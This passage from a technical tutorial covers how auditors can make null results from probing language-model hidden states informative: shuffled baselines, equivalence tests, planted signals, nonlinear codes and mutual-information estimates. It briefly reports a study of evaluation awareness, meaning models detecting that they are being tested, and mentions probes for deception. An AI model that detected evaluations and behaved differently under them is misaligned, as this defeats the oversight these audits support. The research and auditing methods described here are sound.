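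The shuffled score can be well above 0.5 for other reasons too. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probed video-language models for whether they had seen enough of a video to answer a question. On one set of examples, probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.578, so that was the appropriate baseline for the real score of 0.827. An auditor who got 0.56 on that set and compared it with 0.5 might have reported finding the concept, even though probes trained on shuffled labels could score as high.

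How the auditor shuffles the labels matters if something other than the concept predicts them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by detecting a hidden state's token position, because some positions had higher success rates than others. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

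Some studies also require a minimum margin over the shuffled result. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of the shuffled probes and at least 5% above it on average. This keeps trivial effects from counting as detections, but a probe can then fail even when it finds a small, statistically significant effect.

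### Folds that share information

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and scores each fold with a probe trained on the others, so every example is used for both training and testing. As with a single split, near-copies of a text should stay together. Hai and Li therefore used grouped folds, which keep all sentences with the same wording around the marker in the same fold. Random folds would have raised the AUC by at most 0.011 in their data, because every kind of marker appeared in the same contexts. In ordinary text the inflation could be much larger.

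The formula for σ₀ assumes a fixed probe and a separate test set, and cross-validation violates this assumption. The labels that test one probe also help to train the others, so the scores are not independent of the labels. Hai and Li measured the effect by running their whole procedure on pure noise. The standard deviation of the AUC was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, and a test at the nominal 5% level gave false alarms 6.7% to 11% of the time.

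Averaging over several random divisions into folds doesn't remove this problem, because every division uses the same examples. When Hai and Li treated five divisions as five independent experiments, the false-alarm rate rose to 22–37%. They settled on replacing σ₀ with 1.4σ₀, which lowered the rate to 1.7–4.1%. The correction failed only when they deliberately created duplicates by sampling more sentences than they had, which raised the rate to 12%.

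With the correction, reaching the same power takes 1.4² = 1.96 times as many examples. A single held-out set needs no correction, but the auditor cannot train on those examples. The factor of 1.4 comes from one procedure, so a different probe or fold structure needs its own factor, measured with shuffled labels.

Hai and Li's procedure calls a null result "powered" if the data set is large enough for the chosen s and α. This standard is too generous for two reasons. First, the sample-size calculation omits the factor of 1.4 that the final detection test includes, which lowers a planned power of 80% to about 56%. Second, the calculation assumes that the auditor has the best possible direction. In simulations where Hai and Li knew s, fitted probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share of marked texts. Because the detectable share is inversely proportional to the square root of n, making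 up for this would take roughly four to six times as many examples.

### Turning a null result into a bound

Instead of reporting "not significant", an auditor can report how large the AUC could still be. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.50 on 1,000 held-out texts, half of them medical. The one-sided 95% upper limit is

0.50 + 1.645 × 0.018 = 0.53.

If the probe's true AUC were above this limit, a measured AUC of 0.50 or lower would occur less than 5% of the time. For a cross-validated AUC with the factor of 1.4, the limit would be 0.54.

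This limit is different from the smallest effect that the study was designed to detect. With 1,000 texts, the test has 80% power to detect an AUC of 0.545. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) stresses that such a value is not a strict cutoff, since smaller effects can still be detected, though less often. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) similarly separates what a design could detect from what the data exclude. For example, a measured AUC of 0.52 would not be significant, but its upper limit would be 0.55, so the data would not exclude an AUC of 0.545 even though the test had 80% power to detect it.

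The limit of 0.53 applies to the fitted probe, and the best direction may do much better. We can estimate how much better for a mean-difference probe with 4,096 independent, equally noisy coordinates. An AUC of 0.53 corresponds to a separation of 0.107 on new texts. Setting the earlier formula for such a probe's separation, s²/√(s² + 8,192/n), equal to 0.107 gives the largest true separation s consistent with this limit, where n is the number of training texts per class.

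| Training texts per class | Fitted probe's upper limit | Highest AUC of the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

More held-out texts would give a tighter limit on how well the fitted probe performs, but they wouldn't bring its direction any closer to the best one. An auditor with 50 training texts per class could test the probe on a large number of held-out texts and learn only that this particular probe is bad.

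### Equivalence tests

According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero without measuring the whole population. An equivalence test instead checks whether the effect is too small to matter. The researcher first sets the smallest effect of interest. For back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, this may be 9 millimetres, the difference at which patients begin to feel slightly better.

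*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the most common equivalence test, called "two one-sided tests" (TOST). Suppose AUCs between 0.45 and 0.55 are too close to chance to matter. The auditor first tests the hypothesis that the true AUC is 0.55 or higher, then the hypothesis that it is 0.45 or lower. If the auditor can reject both at the 5% level, they can call the probe equivalent to guessing within that margin. The second test keeps the auditor from mistaking a reversed signal, like that of the deception probe that scored 0.147, for guessing.

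With 1,000 held-out texts, a measured AUC of 0.50 passes both tests because its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.53. An AUC of 0.525 is not significantly above chance, but its interval reaches 0.555, so it doesn't establish equivalence either. With 20,000 texts, an AUC of 0.51 would be significantly above chance but still equivalent to chance within the margin. The auditor could then report that the probe detects a trace of the concept that is too weak to matter for the stated purpose.

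Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. A small enough evaluation will not detect any difference, so accepting that result as evidence of equal performance would reward researchers for running weak tests. An equivalence test rewards stronger tests instead, because an evaluation that is too small cannot show that the difference is within the margin.

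*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with their users), shows the difference between ruling out a large effect and having too little data to do so. It tested whether an effect of position could distort its benchmark. For Qwen3-4B, 196 free-form items were enough to limit the effect to within ±4.5 percentage points of zero. The multiple-choice version had fewer items and a bound of ±15.2 points, and the paper reported that result as "unresolved".

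An auditor who doesn't want to defend a particular margin can report the narrowest margin the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) does this when testing whether language models can tell that somebody has altered their internal activity. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the models' answers had an AUC of 0.5007, and the equivalence test put the true value below 0.5015.

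This bound is surprisingly tight, since the uncertainty alone would be about 0.006 with continuous scores and independent trials. The likely explanation is that one of the two models in this experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, which produces an AUC of exactly 0.5 with no sampling error. The bound was correct for these answers, but the model's confidence in them still distinguished altered from unaltered trials, with an AUC of 0.647.

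### Planting a known signal

Power formulas rely on assumptions about noise that real hidden states may violate, and they cannot reveal a programming mistake. A permutation test won't reveal one either. If the code pairs each hidden state with the wrong label, the real and shuffled scores will both be near 0.5, just as they would be if the code were correct and the probe found no signal. A positive control, which runs the test on a signal known to be present, can expose both problems.

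To check that the test could have found the concept, the auditor can plant a known signal in the real hidden states by shuffling the labels and adding a small shift to every state now labelled "medical". The auditor then runs the whole pipeline on the altered data without giving it any information about the planted signal. Repeating this with new shuffles and different shift sizes gives the detection floor, which is the weakest signal that the pipeline finds, say, 80% of the time.

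The auditor should also vary how many coordinates carry the signal. If the noise is equal and independent across coordinates, dividing the shift in each of k coordinates by √k keeps the signal's total strength the same. For example, a separation of 2 requires a shift of 2 in one coordinate, 0.63 in each of ten, or 0.063 in each of a thousand. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) used the same scaling to vary how many of its test questions carried a signal.

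The next table gives the calculated results for 4,096 independent coordinates and 1,000 texts per class. The mean-difference probe is trained on half the texts and tested on the rest. The coordinate test uses all the texts and checks whether any single coordinate differs significantly between the classes, after correcting for 4,096 comparisons.

| Planted separation | AUC of the best direction | Probe detects it | Coordinate test, 1 coordinate | Coordinate test, 10 coordinates | Coordinate test, 1,000 coordinates |
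|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 24% | 100% | 90% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

The probe's results are the same however widely the signal is spread, and its detection floor is a separation of about 0.8. As in the earlier comparison, the coordinate test does better when the signal is concentrated, so an auditor who planted a signal in only one coordinate would have concluded the test was excellent. In real hidden states, the noise differs between directions and the coordinates are correlated, so the auditor should plant signals along many directions and expect the floor to vary.

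A positive control helps only if the planted signal is about as weak as the one the auditor might miss. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports a null result from physiological recordings in which all the controls passed. A later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect on individuals. The controls showed that the equipment worked, but they tested effects that were much easier to detect than the effect of interest.

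Researchers can also misread a detection floor. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, asked whether 15 measurements of a partly trained network could identify another network that would react in the same way to a change in training. The measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo runs did at least as well. Truong then planted a signal of increasing strength, and the test detected it only at a level well above the corresponding component of the real measurements. Truong concludes that low sensitivity is unlikely to explain the null result. The control seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a test would usually miss a real signal below its detection floor.

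Ferrara used a more realistic control for the study of altered activity. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 kinds of alteration, Ferrara tested it on 100 new ones. The fine-tuned model correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones, so the scoring pipeline could register a correct report. A linear probe also detected the alterations from the hidden states of the two main models, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. None of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well. Neither missing information nor a broken test therefore explains why the original models failed to report the alterations.

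One way to check that a probe could have found a concept is to test it on a similar concept that the model certainly encodes. An auditor looking for signs of deception might first check that the same pipeline, with the same number of examples, can detect sarcasm. The auditor could instead plant a signal by adding a fixed shift to the hidden states of one class. Planted shifts are easier to adjust, but they move the mean of that class and so test only for signals that a linear probe can read. A pipeline could detect every planted shift and still miss a concept that shows up only in the square of a coordinate.

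## Looking for concepts that a linear probe cannot read

If two classes have the same mean hidden state, the separation s is 0, and no choice of weights will give the classes different average readings. The hidden states may still encode the concept in how their coordinates combine, or in how widely they scatter around their mean.

### Two codes with equal means

Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only one of them still has to guess the label, so each alone carries 0 bits about it. A researcher who screened coordinates one at a time would therefore discard both, even though together they determine the label and carry 1 bit about it.

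A fitted linear probe does no better. Along a direction w, texts with label 1 give w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁ equally often, and texts with label 0 give w₁ + w₂ and −w₁ − w₂ equally often. Both sets are symmetric around 0, so every direction has an AUC of 0.5. A probe that can multiply can separate the labels using the product h₁h₂, which is −1 for label 1, where the coordinates differ, and +1 for label 0, where they match.

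Disc colour in the Othello model from the first section is a natural example. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is. That explains why linear probes read ownership much better than colour in the results Lee and colleagues describe. Researchers had first read the colours with nonlinear probes.

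The other basic code uses variance. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, but their variance is 1 for non-medical texts and 1.1 for medical ones. Every projection then has mean 0 in both classes and an AUC of 0.5. The squared length of the hidden state, h₁² + … + h₄₀₉₆², averages 4,096 for non-medical texts and 4,505.6 for medical ones, with standard deviations of 90.5 and 99.6. The difference in squared length between a random medical text and a random non-medical one averages 409.6 with a standard deviation of 134.6, so squared length has an AUC of Φ(3.04) = 0.999.

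### What a single projection can still show

A reading can have an AUC of 0.5 and still be distributed differently in the two classes. In the exclusive-or example, the sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 when the coordinates differ and +2 or −2 when they match. A rule with two thresholds, which answers "differ" when the sum is between −1 and 1, is always right. This single projection therefore contains the full bit of information, although no single threshold can extract it.

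The Cramér–Wold theorem, which Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published in 1936, shows that if two distributions of hidden states differ, their projections onto at least one direction also differ. The proof uses the averages E[exp(i t·h)], where i is the imaginary unit. Taken over all vectors t, these averages completely determine a distribution. Each t equals aw for some unit vector w and number a, so t·h = a(w·h), and each average depends only on the readings along one direction. If the two distributions gave the same distribution of readings along every direction, all their averages would agree, so they would be identical.

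For a yes/no concept, the hidden states are therefore independent of the concept exactly when the readings along every direction have the same distribution in both classes. In principle, checking every direction for any difference would show whether this is true. A typical single-direction test checks only one direction, and only for a difference in the mean.

In practice, the difference along each direction can be too small to detect. In the variance example, the absolute value of the reading along any one direction has an AUC of only 0.515, and an auditor would need about 9,000 held-out texts to detect that with 80% power. Exclusive-or over many coordinates is even harder to detect. Suppose 20 coordinates each hold +1 or −1 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the label records whether the number of +1s is even. Any 19 of the coordinates carry no information about the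 label. Multiplying the signs of all 20 gives the right label 70% of the time, but the best possible rule based on their sum is right only about 50.5% of the time. An auditor would need more than 60,000 texts to distinguish that from guessing.

### A feature stored by distance from a centre

In 2026, BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The puzzle uses a small network that predicts eight yes/no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a question. At one layer, which has 64 numbers, seven of these features each have a direction, but a linear probe cannot read the eighth. Entrants had to find the eighth feature and explain how the network stores it.

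One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network on each feature. For seven features, both had AUCs of at least 0.995. For "mentions a country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. The solver then tested possible explanations, starting with the simplest. Country was not a logical combination of two other features, since none of 63 combinations matched its label in more than 51.2% of texts. Nor did each class cluster around its own centre, because assigning texts to the nearest class mean was right only 49.5% of the time. The remaining tests came closer:

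| Reading used to predict "country" | AUC |
|---|---|
| Length of the hidden state | 0.21 |
| Quadratic probe of eight principal components | 0.973 |
| Square of the reading along the "food" direction | 0.976 |

The reversed score for length showed that texts mentioning a country tended to have shorter hidden states. The quadratic probe's weights on squares and products form a matrix whose eigenvectors are the axes along which the score curves. One axis had an eigenvalue more than three times as large as any other, and its cosine with the direction for "mentions a food" was 0.87. The network had stored two unrelated features on nearly the same axis. The sign of the reading along this axis shows whether the text mentions a food, and a reading close to zero means that it mentions a country.

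Another solver found a two-dimensional version of the same pattern, with the country texts near the centre of a plane and the rest further out. To test whether the network used distance from the centre, the solver moved the hidden states. Moving them outward changed the network's answer from "country" to "no country" in 99.2% of cases, and moving them inward changed it the other way in 82.1%. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases.

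An auditor could have caught this with linear probes at the neighbouring layers. A third solver's linear probes for country were right 99% of the time one layer earlier and 96% one layer later, compared with 43% at the puzzle layer. Probing adjacent layers takes little compute, so it should come before more elaborate methods.

The puzzle shows that such codes are easy to produce, but not how often they arise, because BlueDot advertised it as an exception to how most networks store features. The solver who found the food axis also trained a new network with a penalty for letting a linear classifier read the country feature. On the part of the network reserved for that feature, a linear probe scored 0.519 and a small neural network scored 0.974.

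### Symbols stored by size in a recurrent network

Ordinary training can also produce an encoding that linear probes miss. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied gated recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep a single hidden state. The networks had to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order, so the final hidden state had to hold the whole sequence. Giving each symbol its own direction at each position would take 270 directions, but the network most relevant here had only 64 dimensions.

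It used one direction for each symbol and marked the position by size. In a simplified version that Csordás and colleagues built, the hidden state is

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …,

where x₁ is the vector for the first symbol, x₂ for the second, and so on. The first symbol dominates, because the later terms can add up to at most two-thirds of its size if all the vectors have the same length. The network outputs the first symbol, receives that output as its next input, and subtracts the symbol from its state. The second symbol is then the largest.

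The table gives the share of sequences that each probe decoded without error. The comparison networks were the same size but never received their own output as input, which led them to store symbols in a form that linear probes can read.

| Probe | Networks using size | Comparison networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New recurrent decoder, without its own output | 0.25 | 0.98 |
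| New recurrent decoder, with its own output | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Probe designed for this code | 0.97 | 0.96 |

As a positive control, the comparison networks show that the linear and small-network probes could decode whole sequences from a state of this size, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the probes' failure. The scores of 0.01 and 0.04 exaggerate that failure, because a sequence with even one wrong symbol counts as wrong. A probe that got each of five symbols right 40% of the time would also score 0.01.

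For an audit, the most important result is that the small neural network nearly failed, because many researchers would have stopped there and reported that even a nonlinear probe found nothing. The decoder that succeeded had the same design as the model being probed. An auditor with access to the model should therefore include a probe that computes the same way as the model's later stages.

Csordás and colleagues confirmed the code by editing it. Swapping one symbol for another at the right size made the 64-dimensional network output the new sequence 87% of the time, while edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position or pair of symbols succeeded at most 1% of the time. Larger networks had room for linear codes, and a linear probe decoded at least 97% of sequences in networks with 512 or more dimensions. Csordás and colleagues did not test language models, but they suspect that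 similar codes could arise there because language models have to fit very many features into each hidden state.

### Running nonlinear probes

When a linear probe finds nothing, an auditor should try several kinds of nonlinear probe, because each can miss codes that another would find.

A kernel probe classifies a text by how similar its hidden state h is to the hidden state h′ of each training text. It works like a linear probe trained on the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products when the similarity is (1 + h·h′)². It can learn more irregular boundaries when the similarity is exp(−γ|h − h′|²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

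A nearest-neighbour probe gives each text the majority label of the closest training texts. It can fit a boundary of any shape in a few dimensions, but it fails on the variance example, which has 4,096. The squared distance averages 4,096 × 2.2 = 9,011 between two medical texts and 4,096 × 2.1 = 8,602 between a medical and a non-medical text. Almost every text's nearest neighbours are therefore non-medical, so the probe labels nearly everything non-medical and is right about half the time.

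A small neural network learns its own combinations of coordinates, but the result depends on its random starting weights. The auditor should train it from at least ten different starts, choose the version that scores best on validation texts, and score only that one on the test texts. The auditor should also keep the linear probe in the set, since Hai and Li's flexible probes missed linear signals more often than the linear one did.

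The number of texts limits all these probes. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million squares and products. If a quadratic probe weights each one by its average difference between the classes, estimated from 500 texts per class, its AUC in the variance example would be only about 0.53, although the squared length gives 0.999 without training. A few simple quantities, such as the length of the whole state and its length within chosen subspaces, are therefore worth testing directly. Restricting a quadratic probe to 20 directions leaves 210 squares and products, which is manageable with 1,000 texts, but a null result then applies only to those 20 directions.

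Planting a signal shows what the probes can find, provided the signal is nonlinear. Researchers can plant a variance code by shuffling the labels and moving every state now labelled "medical" 5% further from the overall mean. They can plant an exclusive-or by choosing two directions whose readings are unrelated and labelling each text by whether its two readings fall on the same side of their medians. The exclusive-or method leaves the hidden states unchanged, so the noise is real. Flipping 30% of the labels at random weakens the signal, so even a perfect probe would be right only 70% of the time.

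The probes may find an exclusive-or between the two leading principal components but miss one between two random directions. With 500 training texts per class and independent coordinates, the quadratic probe described above would have an AUC of about 0.50 on the random pair, even with no labels flipped. A null result from that probe would therefore be almost no evidence that such a code is absent.

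### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

When a strong probe succeeds, it may have learned the task itself, which is the problem that the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* address. For part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results, in percent, for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

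| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech.

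Control tasks can also expose a false null result. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a network that had the same word vectors but random weights above them. Neural-network probes were 97.0% accurate on the trained layer and 97.1% accurate on the untrained network, which suggested that training had added nothing. But selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and only 1.6 for the untrained network. Individual words were easier to identify from the untrained network, which probably made up for what it had not learned.

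The random labels have to depend on whatever feature the probe might use as a shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, that feature was a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Even a well-chosen control leaves other explanations open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but a "medical" probe that measured text length could also be highly selective.

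*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method, which probes a model through learned prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The criticism seems right, because a hidden state that identifies the word also determines its random tag. A high control score may therefore reflect how easily the word can be read from the state.

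Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Suppose Alice knows the hidden states and the labels, while Bob knows only the hidden states. How many bits must Alice send for Bob to recover every label? In one version, she sends the first t₁ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on them, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, which costs −log₂ p for each label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels, the total is

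L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label),

where the sum runs over all the later labels. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. A probe that must memorise each word gives a long one, because Alice has already sent many labels before its predictions become useful.

On ELMo's word vectors, a neural-network probe was 93.7% accurate on real tags and 96.3% accurate on random, meaningless ones. The real tags had a shorter description length, however. In this version of the code, they took 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. Voita and Titov found that description length also varied less than accuracy did with the probe's settings and random starting weights.

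Description length is less useful for showing absence. The average saving per label is another lower bound on the mutual information, so a saving of zero is consistent with any amount of mutual information. If 1,000 texts have balanced yes/no labels and the probe needs 2,000 examples to learn the concept, the saving is zero even if the hidden states determine every label.

A strong probe may learn a task itself, which is a reason to doubt positive results but not null ones, since it can't explain why the probe found nothing. For an auditor looking for absence, a high score on random tags is reassuring because it shows that the probe can extract and memorise a lot from these states. The auditor still needs the planted signals, because that score doesn't show that the probe could find an exclusive-or or a variance code.

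A positive result from a nonlinear probe refutes the claim that no probe of that kind can read the concept, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents the concept. If a model encodes "mentions a food" and "asks a question" along two directions, a nonlinear probe can also read whether exactly one of them is true, though the model may never compute this. The puzzle solver had better evidence, because moving hidden states towards and away from the centre changed the network's answers.

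## Estimating mutual information over many dimensions

There is always another family of nonlinear probes to try, so an auditor may prefer to estimate the mutual information I(C; h) directly. Mutual information covers every kind of dependence, including exclusive-or and variance codes, but only if the estimate uses the whole hidden state.

### Mutual information of a single score

Because the hidden state h determines a probe's reading r,

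I(C; h) = I(C; r) + I(C; h | r).

The last term is the information the hidden state adds about the concept once the reading is known. It is never negative, which is why the data-processing inequality holds. Even if an auditor measures the first term precisely, the last term could be anything from zero to the uncertainty about the concept that remains after the reading. In the example where the topic is spread over 4,096 small shifts, one coordinate carries about 0.0005 bits about the topic and the whole state carries 0.80 bits.

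Mutual information computed on a probe's reading can capture nonlinear patterns in that reading, but it still measures only a single direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used it to study whether six open-weight models detect that someone is testing them. They took 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair framed as a conversation with a real user and the other as a conversation with an AI evaluator, and computed a mean-difference direction at each layer. At the best layer, the reading at the prompt's last token separated benchmark questions from real user requests with an AUC above 0.7 in every model.

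Heidari and colleagues then tested whether the reading predicts what a model writes. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times. A second language model scored each output from 0 (no sign that the model is aware of a test) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). The mutual information between the reading and the score stayed below 0.04 nats, or 0.06 bits, at every layer of every model.

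This figure covers only one direction per layer, so it doesn't limit what the rest of the hidden state could reveal about the score. It also doesn't measure the difference between tests and ordinary use, because all the prompts came from a benchmark. The score itself contains little information, since at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. For Nemotron3-49B the share was 99.83%, which makes the entropy of the score only 0.014 nats, so even a perfect predictor of that model's scores would have had mutual information below 0.04 nats. For Olmo3-32B, which had the largest share of nonzero scores, the upper limit is 0.24 nats.

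The highest mutual information for each model was within about 0.006 nats of the highest that random directions reached, so this direction predicts the score hardly better than an arbitrary one. Yet when Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, the average score rose by up to 1.5 points. Low mutual information between a reading and a behaviour therefore doesn't show that the direction has no influence on the behaviour.

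### Why the coordinates' information does not add up

Adding up the mutual information between a concept and each coordinate can overestimate or underestimate the information in the full hidden state. In the spread-out example, the sum is about 1.85 bits, but the true value is 0.80 bits, and a yes/no concept can have at most 1 bit. When the concept is the exclusive-or of two coordinates, the sum is 0 bits and the true value is 1 bit.

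The correct sum has a condition in each term:

I(C; h₁, …, h₄₀₉₆) = I(C; h₁) + I(C; h₂ | h₁) + I(C; h₃ | h₁, h₂) + …

Each coordinate counts only for the information about the label that it adds to the earlier ones. In the spread-out example, later coordinates add less and less because the earlier ones have already made the label fairly certain. In the exclusive-or example, h₁ adds nothing, but h₂ adds the full bit once h₁ is known.

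Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, measured this levelling-off in recordings of thousands of neurons. They estimated how likely each neuron was to fire for each of 32 stimuli, assumed that neurons fire independently once the stimulus is fixed, and averaged the log of P(response | stimulus)/P(response) over simulated responses. Telling 32 equally likely stimuli apart takes 5 bits. In a mouse's visual cortex, 63 neurons halved the uncertainty about which line grating the mouse saw, and 613 came within 1% of 5 bits, leaving almost nothing for the other 8,000 or so recorded neurons to add.

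The method depends heavily on the independence assumption. It reproduced the correlations between neurons well for the gratings, but not in recordings from a salamander's retina. With hidden states, the method could overestimate or underestimate the information. In the earlier example where a small shared disturbance hides the topic, it would give 0.80 bits when the true value is 0.15. For the exclusive-or, it would give 0 bits.

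It also needs a lot of data. Li and colleagues show that having only T observations adds a bias of about K(N + 1)/(2T), for K stimuli and N neurons. With two classes of text, 4,096 on/off coordinates and 1,000 texts, the bias would be 4.1 nats, about six times the most information that a yes/no concept can carry. The small corrections that worked for their recordings could not remove a bias that large.

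### From accuracy to a lower bound

An auditor who already has a working probe can get a bound on mutual information from its accuracy. Suppose the concept has M equally likely values and the probe's guess is wrong with probability ε. Someone who knows the guess is still unsure whether it is wrong, which is worth at most

H₂(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε).

If it is wrong, they also don't know which of the other M − 1 values is right, which is worth at most log(M − 1). This is Fano's inequality. Because the guess depends only on the hidden state, the data-processing inequality then gives

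I(C; h) ≥ log M − H₂(ε) − ε log(M − 1).

For a balanced yes/no concept the last term vanishes, and the bound is 1 − H₂(ε) bits.

| Accuracy | Mutual information is at least |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

The formula requires the true accuracy, so an auditor should use the lower end of a confidence interval. For an accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 held-out texts, this lowers the bound from 0.53 to 0.48 bits. The bound also doesn't account for the probe's confidence. In the spread-out example, the best direction has 94.5% accuracy, which gives a bound of 0.69 of the 0.80 bits. At chance accuracy the bound is zero, which doesn't show whether any information is present.

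*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) applies the inequality to answers that a model fails to give even though they are in its prompt. Each prompt assigns words to names, adds filler text, and then asks for the word that belongs to one name, with about 50 words as possible answers. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word first among the candidates 25.5% of the time, so its choices carried at least about 0.45 nats of information about the right answer. On prompts where the model gave a wrong candidate, a linear probe of the final layer identified the right word 73.9% of the time. The same formula then gives a lower bound of 2.32 nats, out of a possible 3.91.

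Karim and colleagues call the second figure a proxy rather than a formal bound, because selecting the model's errors may change how evenly the right answers are distributed. Both figures also bound information only from below. The model's choices could carry much more than 0.45 nats, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure how much information the model wastes.

Their probes of earlier layers show that a probe can do poorly whether or not the state contains information about the answer. On the same error trials, a probe of the input embeddings was right 1.9% of the time and a probe of a middle layer 8.3%, where guessing would give about 2%. The embedding at the last position contains no information about the answer because it depends only on the last token, an opening bracket. The middle-layer state almost surely determines the answer, by the injectivity result, yet putting 8.3% into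 the formula gives 0.06 nats.

### Estimators and their biases

An auditor who wants to estimate the mutual information itself, not just bound it, can use several methods. Some overestimate it and others underestimate it.

Binning is the oldest way to estimate mutual information. The auditor divides each coordinate into intervals, counts how many texts of each kind fall into each cell, and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Wide intervals discard information, which lowers the estimate, but having too few texts raises it. For a yes/no label, B cells and N texts, chance patterns add roughly (B − 1)/(2N) nats. With 1,000 texts and ten cells along one direction, that is only 0.0065 bits. Three directions with ten intervals each make 1,000 cells, and the estimate for an absent concept rises to about 0.6 bits. If we split all 4,096 coordinates in half, every text sits alone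 in its cell, so the cell predicts the label perfectly and the estimate is 1 bit whether or not the concept is present. Estimating each coordinate separately with two intervals and adding the results also fails, because the small biases add up to almost 3 bits for an absent concept.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed cells. For each text, the auditor finds the distance to the k-th closest text with the same label, then counts the number m of texts with either label within that distance. With balanced labels, m is about 2k if the labels mix freely and k if the classes are far apart. Each text contributes roughly ln(2k/m), so the average ranges from 0 to ln 2, which is 1 bit.

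In many dimensions, the distance between two texts hardly depends on whether they share a label. In the spread-out example, the squared distance averages 8,192 for texts with the same label and 8,202 for texts with different labels, with a standard deviation of about 180. With 500 texts per class and k = 3, the estimate would be roughly 0.1 bits instead of 0.80. The error is larger in the variance example from the previous section, where the true value is nearly 1 bit. Most texts close to a medical text there are non-medical, so the estimate comes out at about −2 bits, which common software reports as 0.

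Heidari and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour estimator on two single numbers, which avoids the problem with distances in many dimensions. Their data caused a different problem, because each prompt's reading appeared three times, once for each answer, and nearly all the scores were tied. They used the same procedure for their random directions, which is one more reason to trust the comparison with those directions over the absolute figure.

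Classifier-based estimates subtract a probe's average log loss on new texts from the entropy of the label, as in the bound that Pimentel and colleagues used. They are too low on average, because a trained probe can't predict the label better than the true probabilities do. In the spread-out example, a mean-difference probe with well-calibrated probabilities would give 0.48 bits after training on 500 texts per class and 0.10 bits after training on 50. A badly overconfident probe can give a negative value. The same calculation on the training texts tends to give estimates that are too high.

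| Method, with 500 texts per class | Topic spread over 4,096 coordinates (truth: 0.80 bits) | Topic absent (truth: 0 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two intervals per coordinate, counted jointly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
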